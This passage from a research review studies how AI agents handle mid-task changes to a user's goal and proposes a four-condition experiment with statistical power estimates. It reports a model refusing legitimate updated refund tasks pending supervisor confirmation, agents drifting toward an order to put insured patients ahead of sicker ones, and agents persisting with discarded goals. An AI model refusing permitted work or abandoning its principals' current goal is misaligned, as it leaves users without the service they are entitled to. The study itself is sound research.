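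Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on IntentFlux, where users revise and withdraw details but don't switch tasks. They added a tracker, a model that reads the conversation, keeps a list of the requirements still in force, and removes conclusions that depended on a discarded requirement. This raised the average task score of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.37 to 0.47. When they replaced the tracker's list with the true final intent, the score rose to 0.55. Errors in the list therefore lowered the score, but even with a perfect list the agent scored well below the 0.78 they report for a single message.

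Here are the two results next to the test by Laban and colleagues, in which the user only ever added information:

| Test | Model | Goal not restated | Goal restated | Everything in one message | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tack and colleagues, two switches | GPT 5.5 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 67% |
| Laban and colleagues, additions | GPT-4o | 59 | 77 | 93 | 53% |
| Zhang and colleagues, revisions and withdrawals | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 55 | 78 | 44% |

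The last share is only a rough estimate because the two experiments evidently differed in some way. Conversations with revisions scored 47 in the comparison that produced the 78, but 37 in the other experiment.

Restating the goal recovers much of the loss in all three tests, but never all of it. If unclear requests had been the only problem, a complete restatement should have recovered nearly all of the loss. The tests provide little evidence about reconciliation, because the agent only has to give a final answer and has almost nothing in its environment to repair.

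Zhang and colleagues' simulated services for food delivery and travel are closer to real agent work. In these simulations, the 0.10 loss in partial credit disappeared when the user restated the final intent near the end. This is encouraging for users who can restate their request in full, but the loss was already small.

### Naming the right goal and not pursuing it

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, some agents bought the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. These are the clearest cases of agents knowing the goal but failing to carry it out. Menon and colleagues describe some of the models as aware of the correct goal but seemingly unable to pursue it effectively.

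They seem to base this on what the agents wrote and bought, not on a separate graded question like the one Tack and colleagues used. The purchases are better evidence than the writing, because an agent can mention a goal without acting on it. An agent that spends every new budget on the new goal must have registered it.

The goal-reversal test is less clear. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old goal, but Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to notice the edited instructions or noticed them and carried on anyway. This result is the best example of action continuation, but it may therefore be a failure to track the goal.

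Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, report a result that looks like direct evidence that agents disregard what they know. They tested agents on tasks that require facts from earlier sessions. For example, a customer agrees to a partial refund in one session and to a different amount in another, and later asks the agent to pay the refund. The amount is no longer in the conversation, so the agent depends on its memory.

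One kind of memory searches earlier sessions for passages similar in meaning to the current request. In 55 sessions with an updated fact, the search returned the latest value, but GPT-4.1 mini used it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra call the share of sessions in which the model didn't use the value, here 25 of 55 (45%), the ignore rate. The rate was 53% with an earlier, simpler search based on shared words.

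These rates are upper bounds because a program counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's tool calls, and it could miss a value the agent wrote in a different format. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program on seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value.

"Ignore" is also a misleading word for what the agents did. The search returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. According to Mishra and Mishra, agents then averaged the values, asked which one was right or picked the old one. Asking is sensible when two amounts conflict, but it counts towards the ignore rate if the agent doesn't then use the right value.

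The same model did far better when its memory was a full transcript of the earlier sessions in order. It completed 95% to 100% of the tasks that involved an updated fact, even though the transcript also contained the old value. The model could therefore use the latest value when it could tell which value was latest. The ignore rate mostly measures failure to identify the current value, so it belongs with the evidence on tracking. The transcript result also agrees with other evidence that a single old value does little harm.

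Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated refund tasks with the full transcript, while the three models in the main experiment completed all of them. Opus quoted the right amounts but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, noting that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages".

This agent recognized the new goal but treated it as suspicious. Mishra and Mishra point out that a customer who renegotiates a refund over several sessions looks much like a fraudster, so the agent's caution may have been right. This comes from a small test in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all the tasks under the same conditions.

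An agent can also know a fact without noticing that its plan contradicts it. For example, the memory system CUPMem did much better on STALE's direct questions than on its ordinary requests. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) notes that the updated information was visible in 68% of CUPMem's failures on those requests.

They suggest that a plan can depend on an old fact without mentioning it. They define a response as dependent on a detail if changing the detail's current value would change the substance of the response. For example, if a user moves from Seattle to Austin and then asks for weekend ideas, a list of hikes near Seattle depends on the old address. Checking the list's claims would not reveal the problem, because the list never says where the user lives.

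Sun and He's system therefore works in the other direction, taking each changed fact and checking whether the draft still fits the new value. To repair the draft because of such a change, the system needs a quotation for the old value and a later one for the new value. On STALE, it scored 74%, compared with 69% for both an earlier version and a control that had the same evidence and number of model calls but didn't establish changes this way. Most of the gain came from ordinary requests and from questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Agents can apparently miss consequences of an update that they would recognize if prompted to check.

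### The same model with and without reasoning

Reasoning could help in several ways. It gives a model a chance to notice the change, put the current details in one place and work out what else has to change. Tack and colleagues found almost no benefit for GPT 5.1:

| GPT 5.1 | GSM8K, one message | GSM8K, six changes | BIRD-SQL, one message | BIRD-SQL, six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 97.5% | 83% | 73% | 64% |
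| With reasoning | 98% | 82% | 72% | 66% |

In the conversations that changed partway through, the model with reasoning on answered two more questions correctly on one dataset and two fewer on the other. With reasoning off, the model may have worked through the problems in its visible answers, which would make the two settings more alike. But if the model failed mainly because it didn't think before answering, we would expect reasoning to help more.

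Menon and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning in several settings, and the results were mixed. In the first three rows of the table, the models continued their own history.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reversed after 15 steps | Only the reasoning version usually switches | Both versions switch |
| Planned switch after 16 steps | Only the standard version drifts much | Neither drifts much |
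| Planned switch after 32 steps | Both drift noticeably | Neither drifts much |
| Continuing GPT-4o-mini's drifted run | The reasoning version resists better but doesn't fully recover | The reasoning version resists better but doesn't fully recover |
| Continuing GPT-4o-mini's run after a 16-step first phase | Neither reliably recovers fully | Only the reasoning version does |
| Continuing GPT-4o-mini's run after a 32-step first phase | Neither reliably recovers fully | Neither reliably recovers fully |
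| Emergency room, pressure without a switch | Only the reasoning version drifts | Only the standard version drifts |

Reasoning helped Sonnet most in the reversal test, where the agent has to notice that its instructions now contradict everything it has done. At least after 32 steps, it helped less in the planned switches, where models generally knew the new goal already. This may be because reasoning mainly helps an agent recognize the goal and does less to make it clean up old work.

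Gemini doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Its reasoning version fully recovered from a borrowed 16-step first phase, which required correcting the inherited portfolio as well as recognizing the new goal. In the emergency room setting, reasoning seems to have hurt Sonnet. One guess is that it gave the model more opportunity to reconsider an order to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones. Each cell in the table summarizes only five or ten runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

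Very short reasoning has been useful only when there are few old values. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the current value of a variable that had two, four or eight old values. Raising the limit on answer length made no difference by itself. Accuracy improved when they told the model to identify the latest assignment in at most one sentence before answering, although every remaining error was an old value.

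With 256 old values, the same instruction raised GPT-4o's score only from 3 to 4 correct answers out of 36. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can reason at length, made no mistakes on these prompts.

This is what we would expect from interference. The model has to find the latest assignment before it can write a sentence naming it, and it can make the same mistake there as in a direct answer. A model that can reason for thousands of tokens can collect several candidates and compare their positions. But GPT-5 and Gemini differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the difference in results.

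A model can also reject the update while reasoning. Wu and colleagues found models convincing themselves to return to the original problem. Shortening the reasoning didn't stop models from doubting updates. Qwen3-8B still doubted updates to competition mathematics and programming problems when it used Chain of Draft, a method in which the model writes only terse notes.

Once a model accepts an update, it can sometimes revise its reasoning efficiently. When Wu and colleagues added their reassuring text, GPT-OSS-20B solved about as many programming problems after late updates as after early ones. It never needed more than about 110% of its usual amount of reasoning, whereas starting over after an update at the 90% mark would have taken about 190%.

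Step-by-step reasoning may even make it harder for a model to find outdated assumptions that a draft relies on without stating. When Sun and He asked GPT-5.5 to look for such assumptions, it found 38% of them, but only 13% when they gave it worked examples or told it to reason step by step. The rates look like multiples of one-sixteenth. If there were only 16 cases, the drop is from six to two, which is weak evidence. Still, a model that reasons through a draft sentence by sentence could easily overlook an assumption that no sentence states.

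### Larger and newer models

Model size seems to matter mostly at the lower end. Wu and colleagues inserted updates into the reasoning of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The two larger models handled the updates properly, but the smallest fell far below its usual accuracy, even on GSM8K. Similarly, only nano fell well behind in the GPT 5.4 family.

Beyond that point, extra size doesn't remove the problem, since even the strongest models show losses on GSM8K. Keeping track of the goal may not require a large model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a tracker with 9 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 122 billion. An untrained 2-billion-parameter tracker lowered the score from 0.37, the result without a tracker, to 0.27. Training it on a larger model's corrections raised the score to 0.45.

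Stronger models may also make better use of reminders. Guo and colleagues told models that only explicit updates count and that later mentions of earlier choices don't. In dialogues that mentioned an old value again near the end, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 89% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 12% to 7%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the reminder increased interference in the smaller model by drawing its attention to the "earlier choices" it mentioned.

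Search-based memory shows no simple advantage for stronger models. In Mishra and Mishra's three settings, the share of updated-fact tasks that each model completed was:

| Model | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 38% | 37% |

GPT-4.1 did as well as or better than its smaller version everywhere, but Haiku had both the best and the worst results. Chance also plays a large part, since GPT-4.1 mini's score in customer support ranged from 45% to 90% over three repetitions. The other two models had only one run each.

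Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, still had some of the same trouble with search-based memory, completing 75% of the updated customer-support tasks. It completed all of them with either a full transcript or a summary that a model rewrote after each session, which naturally keeps the latest value. None of the models in these comparisons came out in autumn 2026. The newest include Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Guo and colleagues tested on long operational logs. Only GPT 5.1 had to state the user's current goal at each turn.

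## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Restating the goal recovers only part of the lost performance. The rest of the loss could come from the agent's history, which still describes the old task, or from the environment, which still contains work done for that task. Ordinary tests can't separate these two causes because they compare an interrupted agent, which is exposed to both, with an agent that had the full instructions from the start.

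### Four continuations of one run

Researchers could vary the history and the environment separately by branching a single run. They let the agent work on the first instruction until it reaches a defined stage, save its history and environment, and then continue in four ways. The agent either keeps its history and reads the update, or starts with an empty history and reads only the final instruction. The environment either stays as the agent left it or returns to its starting condition. For the trip to Carnegie Mellon, the four cells look like this:

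| | Map reset | Map left as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh history | The agent reads a request for a trip from Randyland and finds an empty form | The agent reads the same request and finds a form that already contains downtown |
| History kept | The agent remembers entering downtown, reads the update and finds an empty form | The agent remembers entering downtown, reads the update and finds downtown in the form |

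The fresh, reset cell is the full-information baseline, and the kept, unreset cell represents the ordinary interrupted agent. Interference and anchoring should mainly lower success when the agent keeps its history, while failed reconciliation should mainly lower it when the old work is still there. A task that is too hard lowers success in all four cells.

Saving and restoring an environment is practical for software. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilds a half-finished code project by applying saved changes to a clean copy. For a whole machine, it replays the recorded commands and saves the result, including any running programs. This approach can't undo a sent email or a real trade, so the experiment needs simulated services.

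The same grader has to mark all four cells. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that shop and save videos or places online for someone wearing a camera, provides a useful notation. Let x be the current state of the website and G the set of states that satisfy the user. A changed request turns (x, G⁻) into (x, G⁺), which changes the goal but leaves the website as it was. A run in any cell should count as a success only if its final state is in G⁺.

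A task can reveal a failure of reconciliation only if something in x conflicts with G⁺; otherwise the agent has nothing to repair. Before comparing the cells, researchers should therefore record how much of the saved work the update has made wrong.

### A worked example

These success rates are invented to show the calculation:

| | Environment reset | Environment left as it is | Cost of the old environment |
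|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh history | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| History kept | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| Cost of the history | 16 points | 18 points | |

The old history lowers the score by 17 points on average and the old environment by 5, which together account for the whole 22-point loss between the baseline and the interrupted agent. The interaction is 18 − 16 = 2 points, so the old history does slightly more harm when the environment still matches it.

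If real results looked like this, the history would account for more than three quarters of the loss, and failed reconciliation could be at most a minor cause. If the 54% and the 66% were swapped, the environment would account for most of the loss. An ordinary test would produce 70% and 48% in both cases.

The size of the interaction depends on how we expect two separate causes to combine. If their effects add up, the last cell should be 70 − 16 − 4 = 50%. But a run that has failed because of the history can't fail again because of the environment. If the two causes act independently, the last cell should be 70% × (54/70) × (66/70), or about 51%. The invented 48% is about 3 points below that.

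### How many tasks and runs it would take

An experiment with 165 different tasks in each cell, as many as InterruptBench has in total, would probably miss the environment effect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of their difference (its typical variation by chance) is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

The standard error of the difference between 54% and 48% is about 5.5 points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 6 points falls well short of the 11 needed. Averaging the environment effect over both history conditions reduces the standard error to about 3.8 points, which is still too large for a 5-point effect to be significant. The 17-point history effect would be clearly significant.

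Researchers would need about 730 tasks per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the environment effect, and about 18,000 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction.

Running the same tasks in all four cells is a cheaper solution. Very hard tasks then fail everywhere and very easy ones succeed everywhere, so neither kind adds noise to the difference. Let b be the share of tasks that succeed only with a reset environment and c the share that succeed only without one. The difference is b − c, and its standard error is

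SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

If b is 14% and c is 8%, the difference is still 6 points but the standard error falls from 5.5 to 3.6.

The gain from pairing varies by model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 125 tasks with and without changing instructions. Judging by the intervals they report, pairing reduced the standard error from about 5.8 points to 4.3 for GLM 5.2, but only from about 5.6 to 5.3 for Claude Opus 4.7.

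Much of the remaining noise may be luck, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Repeated runs reduce this part. Let v be the variance that comes from real differences between tasks in how much the reset helps, and e the variance that comes from luck. With r runs of every task in every cell,

SE = √[(v + e/r) / n].

In the example, v + e is about 0.216. If v is 0.02 and e is 0.196, five runs per task reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, and the 6-point difference becomes clear. More runs could not reduce the standard error below 1.1 points, because the 165 tasks are only a sample.

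Five runs of each task in each of the four cells come to 3,300 runs per model. The analysis must not treat five runs of one task as five separate tasks, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Xu and colleagues avoid this error in their study of outdated experience by resampling whole tasks, jointly for all models and conditions.

### Studies that have run part of the design

No study appears to include all four cells with a changed instruction, though several include two or three of them with an instruction that stays the same.

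The closest experiment is in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the agent company Letta. GPT-4o mini first attempted a set of command-line tasks. Other models then took over its failed runs, receiving either just the environment it had left behind, that environment with a summary of its actions, or that environment with the full record of its actions. Models did worse with the old environment alone than with a clean start, worse again with the summary, and worst with the full record.

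This covers every cell except the one with the history kept and the environment reset. It suggests that history and environment both do harm, but Letta reports only the order of the three conditions, not how much harm each factor does. Average success fell from 26.3% on the original tasks to 11.2% on the recovery tasks. If the first figure includes tasks that GPT-4o mini had solved, the tasks left for recovery are also harder.

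*SWE-Residual* compares the two cells with a fresh history. Five models received the same programming request with either a clean project or one that another agent had wrongly declared finished. Success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower with the inherited project, and GPT-6 Sol's fell from 66% to 34%. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, the same checks failed at the end as at the start, although the models passed most of those checks when they began with a clean project. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents treated the inherited work as defining what remained to do.

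The invented figure of 5 points for the environment effect may therefore be far too small. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose projects with errors that the previous agent had missed, and nobody told the next agent about those errors, whereas an agent that receives an update is at least told what has changed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *CompAct-Bench* and got the opposite result. They took coding tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three attempts and had the model start again without any history, from either the original project or the project as it stood partway through a successful run.

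| Point in the successful run | Success from the original project | Success from the partly finished project |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% |

The old work helped here because it came from a successful run and the goal hadn't changed. But the table overstates the benefit, because the agent could take only as many actions as the successful run had left. At the 75% point, an agent starting from the original project had to do the whole task with a quarter of the actions the successful run had used.

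History can also help. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped a coding agent partway through a project and had three models take over with or without its full record. The record raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points and cut the median number of steps by more than half. Its effect was probably better than in Recovery-Bench because these runs weren't all failures and the new agent had instructions to check the record against the project.

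*EgoUseBench* offers a rough comparison between the baseline and the ordinary interrupted agent. On tasks with the same final goals, average success was 64.2% when agents received the video before they started and 63.4% when new video and requests arrived while they worked. The small difference doesn't rule out failures of reconciliation, since only some changes make earlier work wrong. Agents had more trouble when new video invalidated an earlier choice than when it first revealed what the user wanted.

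Other studies each cover a single cell or row of this design. InterruptBench tests interrupted agents with their history and environment intact. Arike and colleagues tested agents with emptied histories and old portfolios, which is close to the cell with a fresh history and an unreset environment. IntentFlux compares fresh and kept histories, but its main test leaves almost nothing in the environment to repair.

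Old work and history seem to help when they suit the final goal and hurt when they don't, so the environment effect could average near zero despite large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. To see this, researchers would need to record how much of the old work was still valid.

### Separating causes within a cell

A large history effect could still come from interference, action continuation or anchoring. Having the user change the starting point twice, from downtown to the airport and then to Randyland, helps tell them apart. If the agent then goes back to using downtown as the starting point, that suggests anchoring, while going back to the airport fits interference better.

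To test interference directly, researchers can vary how often an old address appears in the history, for example once, five times or twenty times, and use unrelated text to keep the history's length constant. The position of the mentions must also stay constant, because when Guo and colleagues had a user repeat an old preference near the question, at least 94.5% of the outdated answers from a Qwen and a Llama model gave that preference. The extra mentions should be plain records of the past, because Chen and colleagues found that even a proposal the user has rejected can mislead a model.

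To test commitment, researchers can label the same record as either the agent's own work or another agent's, changing nothing else. If the agent is defending its own decisions, it should adapt better when they are attributed to another agent. If action continuation is the cause, the label should make little difference, because the pattern is the same in both versions.

Rewriting the record as a list of notes can separate continuation from interference. The notes give the same facts and mention each old address as often as before, but leave out the sequence of situations and actions. Removing that sequence should help an agent that copies its earlier steps, but not one that confuses old and new addresses. Letta found that a summary did less harm than a full record, which fits the continuation view, though a summary is usually also shorter and contains fewer old details.

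Using a prefilled history with different words is riskier because small differences in what a record contains can matter more than who wrote it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the agent succeeded 46% of the time after its own outdated experience, 58% after a similar record written by the researchers, and 88% when the researchers' record included a step that checked the result.

Researchers can try such substitutions on a single decision before doing full runs. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) does this with an agent that manages locked and unlocked files. It completes each of 400 saved prompts with five versions of the agent's reasoning, including reasoning from an unrelated episode and an accurate table of every file's state. All five versions start from the same history, so the agents can't end up in different situations before the comparison begins.

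To test whether agents adapt poorly because they doubt that an update came from the user, researchers could send the same update with and without a mark from a verified channel that only the user can write to. A third condition, with a neutral mark of the same length, would show whether the agent responds to the verification or just notices the message more easily.

To test the reconciliation explanation, the update can list what the agent has to undo, such as replacing the address in the "From" field and recalculating both times. Since this list repeats the new address, the control message should repeat it as often without mentioning repairs. Both messages should appear in the same place, because placement can affect success. When Xu and colleagues told agents to check the documentation, success rose from 46% to 99% if the instruction came with the request but fell to 29% if it was in the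 system prompt.

Finally, each change should run in both directions, with half the agents switching from downtown to Randyland and half from Randyland to downtown, because a model may already favor one value. In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, agents without experience always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

### What each explanation predicts

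In this table, the user has changed the starting point from downtown to the airport and then to Randyland.

| Explanation | Where success should fall | Change that should matter most | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | With the history kept | More mentions of old addresses lower success | Enters the airport, even in an empty form |
| Action continuation | Mostly with the history kept | Notes without the action sequence raise success | Goes on to select walking without correcting the address |
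| Commitment to the first goal | With the history kept | Labelling the record as another agent's raises success | Returns to downtown or defends the result for it |
| Doubt about the update | With the history kept | A verified source raises success | Questions the change or sets it aside |
| Failed reconciliation | With the environment left as it is | A list of what to undo raises success | Plans the trip from Randyland but leaves the airport in the form |
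| Unclear request | With the history kept | A complete restatement raises success | Changes or keeps the wrong details, such as the destination |
| Task too hard | In all four cells | None of these | Makes mistakes unrelated to the old addresses |

The condition that keeps the history but resets the environment is especially informative, because no existing study covers it and each explanation predicts different behavior there. The form is empty, so an agent can't report the old route just by leaving the page alone. If the problem is interference, the agent will type an old address into the form. If the agent is continuing its earlier actions, it will try to select walking before entering any address. If its only problem is failing to clear what it entered earlier, it should succeed, because the reset has already cleared the form.

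Researchers would need to inspect the actions as well as the final answer to see this. They should also decide how to classify errors before looking at the results, since an old address alone fits several rows of the table.

The rows aren't completely separate, because part of the environment effect may come from continuation or interference. Liu and colleagues found that agents often follow cues in the current situation even when they can't read the task, so a half-finished form could prompt the next click without any history. An old address on the page also enters the history as soon as the agent reads it, and can then cause interference.

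### Problems with the comparison

Resetting the environment makes the agent's history false, because the history shows a completed form when the form is now empty. If the agent isn't told about the reset, it may fail for a reason unrelated to the user's change. A notice addresses this, but it is itself an update that the agent may overlook or distrust. A general announcement may not be enough, since one barely helped in Xu and colleagues' tests.

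One solution is to give the agent an accurate description of the environment in all four cells. But the description also does some of the reconciliation for the agent by pointing out the old address in the form. Running the experiment with and without the description would show how much this affects the results.

Clearing the history removes useful facts along with outdated ones. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had six models continue 739 partly finished tasks. Every model met all of a task's requirements more often with the full history than with an organized summary, by 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-5.4, for example, did so on 58% of tasks with the full history, 52% with the summary and 45% with only the most recent part of the history. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) likewise found that agents that kept only their plan didn't perform as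 well as they did with their full history.

The history effect is therefore a net figure. In the invented example, the history might lower the score by 25 points by misleading the agent and raise it by 8 by supplying useful facts, which gives the measured drop of 17. Adding a list of the still-valid facts to the final instruction would make the comparison fairer. However, whoever writes the list has already separated the valid facts from the outdated ones, and that sorting is part of the task's difficulty. It would be best to report results both with and without the list.

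A fresh history is also shorter, and its final instruction is complete, whereas an interrupted agent usually gets only a short correction. An extra condition that replaces the old history with neutral text of the same length can check the effect of length, and the restated-goal test can check the effect of the incomplete instruction.

The *CompAct-Bench* results show that the limit on the number of actions also matters. An agent whose environment has been reset has to repeat work that the others can reuse, so every cell should allow enough actions to do the whole task from the beginning. The researchers should also report how many actions each agent used.

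The hardest problem is that several causes may act together. Suppose 100 runs fail, 30 only because the agent retrieves an old address, 20 only because it leaves old work in place, and 50 for both reasons. Fixing only the first problem would make 30 of those runs succeed, and fixing only the second would make 20 succeed, but fixing both would make all 100 succeed. Someone who tested the two fixes separately would wrongly conclude that half the failures had some other cause.

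Researchers therefore also need to combine the manipulations. Testing every combination of the four, each present or absent, would take 16 conditions in each of the four cells. A smaller experiment would run the four cells first, test each manipulation alone in the cells with the largest losses, and then combine those that could plausibly cause the same failures. A manipulation that has no effect alone may still belong in the combined test, because another cause may have masked its effect.
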